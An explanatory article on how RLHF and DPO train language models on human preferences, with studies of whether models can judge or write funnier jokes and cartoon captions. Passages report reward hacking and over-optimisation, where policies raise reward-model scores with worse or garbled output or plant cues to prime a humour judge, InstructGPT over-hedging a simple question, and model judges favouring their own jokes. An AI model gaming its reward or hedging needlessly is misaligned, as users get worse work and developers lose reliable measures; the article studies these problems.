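# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for subjective behaviour, and its limits when norms shift

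## How does RLHF turn people's judgements into a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It follows pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. People compare outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to score any output, and developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well.

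RLHF is useful where nobody can write down a test for a good answer. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, but not whether a joke is funny. A task is subjective when its success depends on the judgement of an audience, so that competent people can disagree without either being wrong. Humour, tone and tact are examples. Many requests are mixed. If a user asks for a joke of under twenty words, a program can count the words, but the user has to judge whether the joke is funny.

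The method comes from robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach goals that a person can recognise but may be unable to define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of clips a second or two long, asked which was better, and taught the backflip with about an hour of this feedback. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, partly because they regarded summarising as "a subjective task". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a broad range of instructions and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed requests much better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues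 (2023) found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate scoring model in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

### From a joke to a score

Given the prompt "Tell me a joke about a dentist," a pretrained model may well continue with more requests of the same kind, because it has learned to continue web pages, not to answer people. To correct this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good replies to many prompts. Labellers, the people whose writing and choices serve as training data, write these replies. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did this work, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts.

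Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation pushes a model to copy all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. Judging which of two jokes is funnier is also often easier than writing a funny one. So the SFT model generates several dentist jokes for the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better of two. The prompt, the chosen joke and the rejected joke make a preference pair. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine outputs at once for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

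The next step is to fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If joke A scores 2 and joke B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

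Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. Training does this by lowering the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. With the scores above, a labeller who chose A adds 0.31 to the total and one who chose B adds 1.31, so a choice of B pushes the model strongly to narrow or reverse the gap. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every dentist joke would leave the total unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two dentist jokes correctly and still contain no information about whether either is funny.

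Reward models learn real distinctions, but also some unintended biases. When Stiennon and colleagues made a summary inaccurate by swapping the roles of the people in it, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But the model also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

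### From a score to a policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over possible replies. Training it to make its jokes score as highly as possible fails. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, optimising each more than the last, and had labellers judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model's predictions kept rising while labellers' actual preferences fell, until higher scores went with summaries people liked less. The policy was by then producing summaries unlike those the reward model had been trained on, so the scores meant little.

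Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. The objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own outputs of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours replies that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. It also discourages the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time, which for our prompt would be the same dentist pun.

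This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. A joke that the reference model would almost never produce needs a very high score to become common.

To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two jokes, A and B, and A scores one point more. With β = 1, the ideal policy picks A over B 73% of the time, the same rate at which labellers chose it. With β = 0.5, the figure is 88%. With β = 0.1, it is above 99.99%, so the policy almost never produces B, even though B won more than a quarter of the comparisons. How often a model produces what a minority prefers therefore depends partly on the β that developers choose, even when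 the reward model has measured the preference perfectly.

Nobody can apply the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. The usual workaround is a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a dentist joke, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network estimates what score to expect. If the result is above the estimate, PPO makes the joke's words more likely, and if it is below, less likely. PPO also limits how much any one update can change the policy. Over many prompts, the policy shifts towards replies that score well.

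Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy further. The model generates, say, 16 dentist jokes, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Each reply therefore takes 16 times as much computation to generate. The method is also useful for testing a scoring rule. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. As they chose from more samples, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by the reward models.

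The InstructGPT experiments nearly isolate the effect of the preference step, because they compared models with the same architecture and pretraining. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of equal size about 73% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the preference step could also make replies too cautious. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to reward humility about what one knows, which led labellers to favour replies that hedged, and that the reward model learned to score those replies highly.

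The KL penalty does not guarantee that a model stays similar to the original model. Developers can measure the divergence only on the data they have, and the Interconnects essay *How RLHF works, part 2* (spring 2024) observes that models have enough parameters to change substantially while still meeting the constraint on that data.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution above and reads it backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

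r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is still Z(x), but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores. For jokes A and B about the same dentist it cancels, which leaves

p(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))).

Everything on the right is a probability that the two language models can compute, so developers can adjust the policy directly until it predicts the labellers' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 50% for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the chosen joke and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this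 weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO scores new outputs as the policy changes, and by 2024 Interconnects had reported on several papers in which fresh outputs or fresh labels gave better results. For subjective tasks, the choice between the two methods matters less than it may seem, because both use the Bradley-Terry model and have the same optimum.

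### Human preferences in current training

Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgements, among the techniques used after pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this stage by its aim, which is to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches a written constitution. The company still uses crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its list of training text, but does not specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reports may also be used in training.

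Rewards from checkable tasks are the other large part of training. The Fable 5.1 card's review of training covers computer-use environments and reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Such a review makes sense only if some of the reward comes from graders attached to tasks. Checkable tasks can also supply preference data, since a developer can pair a correct reply with a wrong one and mark the correct one as chosen and the other as rejected.

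Anthropic lists these ingredients in descriptions of its training process but doesn't give their proportions. If Claude tells a dentist joke, nobody outside the company can say how much human preference data affected how good the joke is. Claims about what RLHF itself does therefore have to rest on experiments that compare a model before and after preference training.

### Three assumptions

The reward r(x,y) depends only on a prompt x and a reply y. It has no term for who is judging or when, though both matter for subjective tasks.

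RLHF assumes that everyone's choices come from one scoring function. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and treated this as error. That is reasonable when people are judging a backflip, but when they are comparing jokes, a 73% majority for A might mean that every labeller wavers, or that 73 people in 100 always prefer A and the other 27 always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model scores A 1 point higher than B in both cases. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but because of cost, only one of them judged most comparisons, so the training data rarely showed where they disagreed.

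It also assumes that the labels represent the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged training InstructGPT towards the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those inside it, which is some evidence that the results carried over to other people. But all of these labellers had passed the same screening test. A second team, which had not taken the test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, though it came from the same vendors. Neither comparison is much evidence of how well the results would hold for an audience with a different sense of humour.

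The remaining assumption is that preferences stay fixed, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) identify in *Right Now, Wrong Then* as key to current preference-training methods, including DPO. Standard training gives old and new judgements the same weight, so if tastes have changed in between, the conflict looks like noise in the labels. A topical joke that labellers loved one spring still scores highly the following year unless someone collects new comparisons and retrains the model.

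## Can a model learn to predict what people find funny?

RLHF can make a model funnier only if the reward model can predict which of two jokes people would prefer. This is a different skill from writing jokes. If the reward model predicts these preferences badly, training pushes the policy towards the wrong jokes, however well the other steps work.

Much of the evidence comes from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Editors choose three finalists. For many contests, members of the public have also rated the captions online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, so researchers have judgements from both the editors and the public.

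Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) turned the *New Yorker* caption contest into a set of tests in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* One test gave a model a written description of a cartoon and two captions, and asked it to pick the one that the editors or the crowd had favoured. GPT-4, which the team added in 2023, picked the crowd's favourite 73.3% of the time after seeing five worked examples, compared with 83.7% for three people. The people were less accurate at picking the editors' favourites, at 64.6%, while a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task reached 69.8%. A model can exceed human accuracy here because one person's taste can differ from the editors' and a model can learn the editors' habits.

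A model can learn some of those habits without understanding the joke. Hessel and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the captions alone. It picked the editors' favourite 64.5% of the time, about as often as people who could see the cartoon.

### Training a judge on one crowd

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, trained a judge on the crowd's rankings. They used 279 cartoons for training and kept 100 for testing. They made 20 pairs of captions for each training cartoon, 5,580 in all. Half the pairs were easy, with one caption from the crowd's top ten and the other ranked around 1,000th. The rest were hard, with one caption ranked in the 30s and the other between 300th and 309th.

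GPT-4o judged the captions using text descriptions of the cartoons. Almost a quarter of the descriptions it had written contained errors, so the team corrected them. They also had OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview explain why each caption might be funny, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick which of two captions the crowd had ranked higher. For comparison, five well-known figures from the caption contest world judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons.

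| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

These are the published figures. In a February 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues had reported a rise from 67.3% to 82.4% on easy pairs, and 63.2% for the tuned model on hard ones. The caption of the preprint's results table said the model beat the best expert, but the table showed the expert ahead. The published caption says only that the model beat "several human experts". The best expert was Bob Mankoff, who founded the contest and is one of the paper's authors. The expert test used so few cartoons that the gap of less than a point between Mankoff and the model means little.

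The hard pairs are probably closer to the comparisons a reward model makes in RLHF, where the jokes all come from the same policy and so are often of similar quality. The tuned judge was right on 63% of the hard pairs, against 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall reflects real disagreement about close calls, since two experts picked the same caption in only about 68% of these pairs.

Zhou and colleagues trained the judge by supervised fine-tuning. This corresponds to the reward-model step of RLHF, except that a reward model scores each joke separately, while this judge read both captions together. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a crowd's taste from a few thousand comparisons. They did not use the judge to train a model to write captions, so the experiment does not show whether a policy trained on its verdicts would write better jokes.

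### Why describing the audience was not enough

A simpler approach is to tell the model whose taste to predict. Zhou and colleagues wrote eleven such prompts. The most successful had GPT-4o imagine being a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York City reading the magazine. Its accuracy on easy pairs was 76.5%, compared with 73.5% with no persona. When they asked it to imagine being Bob Mankoff, it also scored 73.5%. The team tested most personas on only 200 pairs, so a difference of three points could easily be chance.

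The personas barely changed GPT-4o's choices. When it played a computer science PhD student, it agreed with its other personas 88% of the time. Using newer or larger models didn't help either. With the same kind of prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67.5% and its reasoning model o3 scored 67.0%, both below GPT-4o.

Understanding the jokes doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either, since a model can explain two jokes well and still fail to predict which one a particular crowd will prefer. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured what was funny about the caption. Giving these explanations to GPT-4o without fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%.

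Perhaps the personas failed because a phrase like "New York lawyer" contains little information about what the lawyer finds funny, and a more detailed description might do better. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a group's taste people or models can put into words. Its humour data include Reddit votes on jokes and a record of which *Saturday Night Live* sketches aired and which the show cut for time. The paper compares a model trained directly on texts and preferences with a predictor that uses only explicit criteria, some written as computer programs and others as descriptions that a language model applies.

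In humour, fiction and peer review, the explicit criteria captured between 61% and 85% of the shared preference that the trained model could predict. Spangher and colleagues call humour "highly articulable" and say that jokes can apparently be explained in words, but their software found the criteria by searching through examples of what people had preferred. This fits the caption results, since it may be possible to write down much of an audience's taste, but only after learning it from the audience's choices. The more weight they gave to stated criteria in a preference model, the more of the unstated part it lost, which is a reason for caution about replacing human comparisons with a written scoring guide.

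### Frontier models and a party game

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models do without training on the particular audience. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest card available, and many of the cards are deliberately offensive. The researchers used logs from an online version in which a single player chooses from ten cards. Between January and March 2026, they gave 4,947 rounds to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

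The models matched the player's choice between 13% and 18% of the time, where random guessing would give 10%. These numbers look terrible, but nobody could score very highly on this test. Suppose that 25% of players would pick the most popular card in a round, and the rest would divide evenly among the other nine. A judge that knew these percentages exactly would choose the popular card and still be wrong three times out of four. Two randomly chosen players would agree with each other even less often, in 12.5% of rounds:

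0.25² + 9 × (0.75/9)² = 0.125.

The real percentages are unknown because the researchers had only one player's choice for each round. They could not measure how often people agree, so a score of 18% is hard to interpret by itself.

As a simple baseline, Fettach and colleagues calculated how often each card had won in about 84,000 other rounds, then always picked the card with the best record, ignoring the sentence it was supposed to complete. This rule matched the players 19.1% of the time, more often than any of the five language models. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the players' choices did only slightly better, at 19.8%. The popularity rule requires no understanding of jokes, but it uses a record of what these players like, which the language models did not have.

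The models' errors were systematic. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, so they agreed with each other more than with the players. Part of that difference is expected, because the players were many different people making one choice each, while each model repeated its own choice in 50% to 63% of rounds. But the models also shared some preferences. Four of the five chose cards about bodily functions and sex more often than the players did. Bodily humour made up 31% to 40% of their picks, against 21% for the players. GPT-5.2 was the exception on sex, at 15% against the players' 24%. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than the players did.

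The order of the cards also affected the models' choices. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list, Grok the last and Claude the early ones. A statistical model that used only each card's topic and position, not the sentence to be completed, could predict between 17% and 36% of a model's choices. But position can't explain why the models agreed with each other, because the researchers compared choices made under different card orders, where a habit of picking the third card would lead to different cards. Shared preferences about topics are a more likely cause.

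Fettach and colleagues suggest that RLHF or safety training may have steered the models away from the transgressive humour that the game rewards. The models avoided political and identity cards, which fits this idea, but they also favoured sexual and bodily ones, which fits it less well. The study can't settle the question because it didn't test versions of the models from before preference training.

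### Judging pairs of jokes

Choosing between two jokes is closer to what a reward model does, and general-purpose models can look better on this task. Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, compare jokes by nine language models, identify the comic devices in both jokes and give reasons for their choice. Three people then judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. *HumorRank* used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Pairs of people scored between 0.33 and 0.45. Llama scored between 0.43 and 0.46 with each person, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

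Three people and 90 pairs are a small sample, and a related test by the same researchers was less encouraging. In *HumorGen* (2026), a language model's choices matched the human consensus on 58.3% of 60 close pairs. Ajayi and Mitra consider this well above chance, but a sample this small is weak evidence for that claim.

How researchers ask for a judgement also makes a large difference. Before settling on pairwise comparisons, Ajayi and Mitra asked a judge to rate four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, and combined the ratings into a mark out of 100. The mark was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes, and for almost a third of the news headlines, every joke about the headline got the same mark. A reward based on those marks would give a policy almost nothing to learn from. In a Japanese study, *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), models' ratings of improvised comic answers correlated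 only weakly with people's, and the models gave high scores even to answers unrelated to the prompt.

Models may also favour their own jokes. In a pilot with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one. Ajayi and Mitra treated this as bias and rejected both models as judges. The evidence of bias is weak for GPT-5, because the Llama judge also preferred GPT-5's joke in 84% of its comparisons on the full set of headlines. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, which won only 63% of the time under the Llama judge.

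A judge that works on existing jokes can still fail as a training reward, because a policy will learn to exploit its mistakes. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes an attempt to reward humour in everyday conversations without live human judges. One version used a model of an audience to estimate how likely a reply was to get a laugh. The researchers tested whether a policy could score well by writing nonsense or by planting cues that prime the judge for humour. They added a measure of fluency, which caught shuffled text, but the combined reward also screened out some witty replies and failed further validation. A filter against nonsense can easily remove some wit, which often depends on an odd turn of phrase.

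### Whose taste does a judge learn?

A model that judges humour well for one audience may not do so for another. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyse cartoons the way professional caption writers do. The models learned to identify what is odd about the scene, work out how a caption makes sense of it, and choose between captions. Training included reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing the preferred caption and for reasoning that fitted the picture. Their largest model reached 76.1% on Hessel and colleagues' ranking task, up from 55.6% before this training. On Zhou and colleagues' crowd-ranked pairs, it scored only 62.6% on the easy pairs and 50.9%, close to guessing, on the hard ones.

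A professional captionist showed the same split. This expert got every answer right on the ranking task, which draws heavily on the editors' finalists, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easy pairs and 40% of the hard ones. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while crowds prefer more accessible jokes. This was one person, and the five experts in the earlier study predicted the crowd's choices better, averaging 78% on easy pairs. Still, the result is a reason not to treat expert judgement as a more accurate measure of what everyone finds funny, since it may measure a different preference.

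Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested whether a judge trained on one audience works for another. They had a language model list the differences between jokes in many preference pairs, and reduced these to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. For each new pair, the language model assessed which joke had more of each feature. A simple statistical model learned how much each feature mattered to each audience. The audiences were Reddit voters, paid assessors recruited through the company Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare jokes written by AI.

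| Judge trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit judge was the most accurate of the three on its own audience and almost useless on the other two. Differences in taste may not be the only reason, because the three collections contain different kinds of jokes. Reddit votes also depend on when a joke was posted and how many people saw it, so the judge may have learned what does well on Reddit and not just what Reddit users find funny.

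Some of what the judges learned carried over to other collections. The Scale AI judge did better on Reddit's jokes than on those of its own assessors, and features such as a clear punchline and a subverted expectation helped predict preferences in all three collections. A reward model for humour can therefore learn a few things that many audiences share, but it mostly learns the taste of the people who supplied its labels. High accuracy on new jokes from the same audience, like the 83% on Reddit, does not show how much of that taste other people share.

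## Does training on human preferences make a model funnier?

The judge that Zhou and colleagues trained only had to choose between captions people had already written. Training a model to write funnier captions is harder. *Humor in AI* (2024), by Zhang, Jain and colleagues, was the first large test of this and also used the *New Yorker* contest. It released 284 million crowd ratings of more than 2.2 million captions from 365 contests, and used them to try out the main methods of preference training.

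Most contest entries are not very funny. On a scale where 1 means unfunny and 3 means funny, the average caption scored 1.21, and the top ten in each contest averaged 1.82. The rating site showed promising captions more often, so captions in the top 5% received an average of 821 ratings each, compared with about 85 for those in the bottom half.

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote captions from text descriptions of the cartoons. They trained versions of it with SFT, PPO and DPO. They made 1,000 preference pairs per contest, pairing only captions whose ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the original model wrote 50 captions and the reward model picked the top ten.

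Each version then wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT-4 Turbo compared each set of ten with ten human captions from the middle of the contest's ranking and chose the funnier group overall. In a separate "best pick" test, GPT-4o chose the funniest caption in each group, then the funnier of those two.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Wins overall | Wins on best pick |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.8% | 12.6% |
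| SFT | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| PPO | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |

With only 91 cartoons, chance could move most of these figures by seven to ten points, so PPO's one-point loss is not evidence of a real decline, and DPO's overall gain is uncertain. Best-of-N's gain is more convincing than it looks in the table, because Best-of-N also nearly doubled the model's win rate against captions ranked around 200th and around 1,000th. DPO's improvement on best pick is the clearest, but the DPO version still lost to mediocre human captions more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model with no special training on captions, beat the same human captions in 77% of the overall comparisons.

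Supervised fine-tuning made the captions worse. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it taught the model to imitate captions from the top 1,000 in each contest, most of which were not particularly funny.

### Higher scores, worse captions

The PPO results are puzzling because PPO and best-of-N used the same reward model, which ranked about 74% of caption pairs correctly. Choosing captions by its scores seemed to help, but training the caption-writing model to raise those scores did not.

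Part of the gap comes from the prompts. The original model's 25.8% came from a long prompt with advice on how to write a funny caption, while PPO needed a much shorter one. With the short prompt, the model won only 17.0% of comparisons before PPO began. PPO raised this to 24.7%, the figure in the table, after ten training steps, but the win rate then fell to 16.5% after 20 steps, 9.9% after 30 and 5.0% after 50. Over the same 50 steps, the average reward rose from 0.006 to 0.259, with one small dip.

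Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model could rank ordinary captions but became unreliable once PPO moved the policy away from them. This may be a particular problem for jokes, because small changes in wording matter so much. For a cartoon about aliens at a shopping mall, the winning human caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" Replacing "sporting goods" with "weapons" would remove most of the joke while keeping ten of the twelve words. A reward model that misses such differences will let a policy drift towards captions that resemble jokes but aren't funny.

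Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern in summaries, where scores rose while quality fell. This is called reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how it grows.

A small invented example shows how selection can work where training fails. Suppose a model responds to the dentist prompt with a good joke 10% of the time and a dull one almost all the rest of the time. Once in 100,000 replies, it produces a garbled string. The good joke deserves a score of 2 and gets it, and the dull joke deserves 0 and gets it. The garbled string also deserves 0, but the reward model's training data contained nothing like it, and it gets a 5. The formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then gives these results:

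| Policy | Good joke | Garbled string | Average score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.001% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 45% | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 3% | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| β = 0.25 | 6% | 94% | 4.83 | 0.12 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the jokes improve a great deal and then collapse, while the score keeps rising. Best-of-N with 50 samples and the same faulty reward model would return the good joke more than 99% of the time, because the garbled string would appear in only about one batch in 2,000. Selection is safer here because it can only pick from what the model already writes. That also means it can't help if the model never writes a good joke, and with enough samples it would pick the garbled string too.

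DPO avoids part of the problem because it learns directly from human captions and never needs a score for an unfamiliar one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for its better results. DPO also produced more varied captions, which would help on best pick, where one excellent caption is enough. Best-of-N made the captions more alike and did not improve the best one.

### How good were the judges?

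All the win rates above come from GPT-4 models, so they depend on those models' judgement. To test that judgement, Zhang and colleagues asked different judges to distinguish captions in a contest's top ten from captions ranked around 1,000th. Crowd workers chose the higher-ranked caption in about 61% of pairs, and the higher-ranked group in 58% to 59% of comparisons between groups of ten. GPT-4 Turbo scored 77.5% on groups, and a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor scored 94%. GPT-4 models tended to choose whichever group came first, so the team adjusted the models' decision threshold to correct for this.

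These tests used only human captions, and the judges disagreed much more about captions written by a model. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the captions of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, to the human top ten in 54% of comparisons. Six crowd workers did so in 34%, and the former editor in 1.6%. The editor said the human captions were funnier, better phrased and more concise, and that AI "tends to be too verbose".

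The crowd workers seem to have liked Claude's captions less than those of fairly ordinary contestants. They preferred the human top ten to Claude's captions 66% of the time, but preferred the same top ten to captions ranked around 1,000th only 58% to 59% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, preferred Claude's captions to the ones ranked around 1,000th in 82% of comparisons. Six people are too few to be sure, but GPT-4 probably overrated captions written by models. This would inflate all the win rates for Mistral. It should affect comparisons between two versions of Mistral less, unless one version has more of the features that GPT-4 overrates.

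### What if imitation has already used the preferences?

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra tested preference training after a much more careful SFT stage. For each of 1,200 prompts, two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote 24 jokes in six comic styles, including those of a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic worrier. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. Ajayi and Mitra trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the top ten for each prompt.

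From there they tried DPO, pairing jokes from the top five with jokes from the bottom five. They also tried a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewards replies scoring above the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. For the final test, 15 models wrote jokes for 400 new prompts, and Llama judged every pair.

| Version of Qwen 7B | Comparisons won |
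|---|---|
| Before training | 15% |
| SFT | 64% |
| SFT, then DPO | 63% |
| SFT, then GRPO variant | 57% |

The difference between SFT and DPO was too small to measure reliably. Under a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, DPO did slightly better. The GRPO variant was worse than both under either judge.

The judge's preferences had already decided which jokes the SFT model would imitate, so this result does not show that preferences were useless. In effect, SFT trained the model on the winners of a large best-of-N selection. DPO then reused the same jokes and rankings, so it may have had little to add. The preferences also came from a language model, not people, and only five of the 60 pairs in the paper's human test compared SFT with DPO.

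The GRPO variant failed for a different reason. In standard GRPO, the policy writes new jokes during training, each of which needs a score. To save computation, Ajayi and Mitra used the 24 jokes they already had. Each joke's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or suppresses it, was its rating minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A few outstanding jokes pulled the average up, so most jokes fell below it and the median advantage was −0.479. Ajayi and Mitra argue that training therefore mostly suppressed weak jokes, when it should have reinforced strong ones.

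Their follow-up experiment counts against this explanation. They replaced the ratings with evenly spaced ranks, from 1 for the best joke to −1 for the worst, which removed the skew. The model's rating on 50 headlines fell from 1,094 to 955.

A simpler cause may lie in the training formula, which gives each joke a positive weight proportional to exp(advantage) and trains the model to imitate all 24 jokes in proportion to their weights. Training therefore never directly suppresses a bad joke. The model just imitates it less than a good one, whereas the SFT stage had left out the worst 14. Switching to ranks makes the weights more even, giving the worse half of the jokes about a quarter of the total weight. More imitation of bad jokes would explain why the switch did harm.

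When Ajayi and Mitra gave the SFT model further training on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, its rating by the Llama judge fell from 1,084 to 653. They suggest that jokes for live performance don't work as well on the page.

### Adding a reward for surprise

If reward models miss what makes a joke funny, a better reward might help. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, drew on the theory that a joke sets up an expectation, breaks it, and then lets the audience make sense of the result. The thesis added a score for surprise and relevance to an ordinary humour reward:

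log p(scene | caption) − log p(caption | scene).

A reference model supplies both probabilities. The score is high when the caption is hard to predict from the scene (surprise) but the scene is easy to guess from the caption (relevance). Random text would score well on surprise and should score badly on relevance.

Lange first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate highly rated *New Yorker* captions, then used GRPO with the humour reward, the surprise reward or both. The resulting models barely differed, with any two versions giving identical captions in roughly 68% to 75% of cases.

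Human raters confirmed that the captions had not improved. For each of 20 cartoons, 46 participants ranked three captions: a human one from the top tenth of the contest, one from the SFT model and one from the GRPO model, which was trained with both rewards. The human caption came first in 66% of the 920 rankings, the SFT caption in 19% and the GRPO caption in 15%. In direct comparisons, the SFT caption beat the GRPO caption 51.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Lange's humour judge, by contrast, picked the trained models' captions over a broader sample of human captions about 60% of the time.

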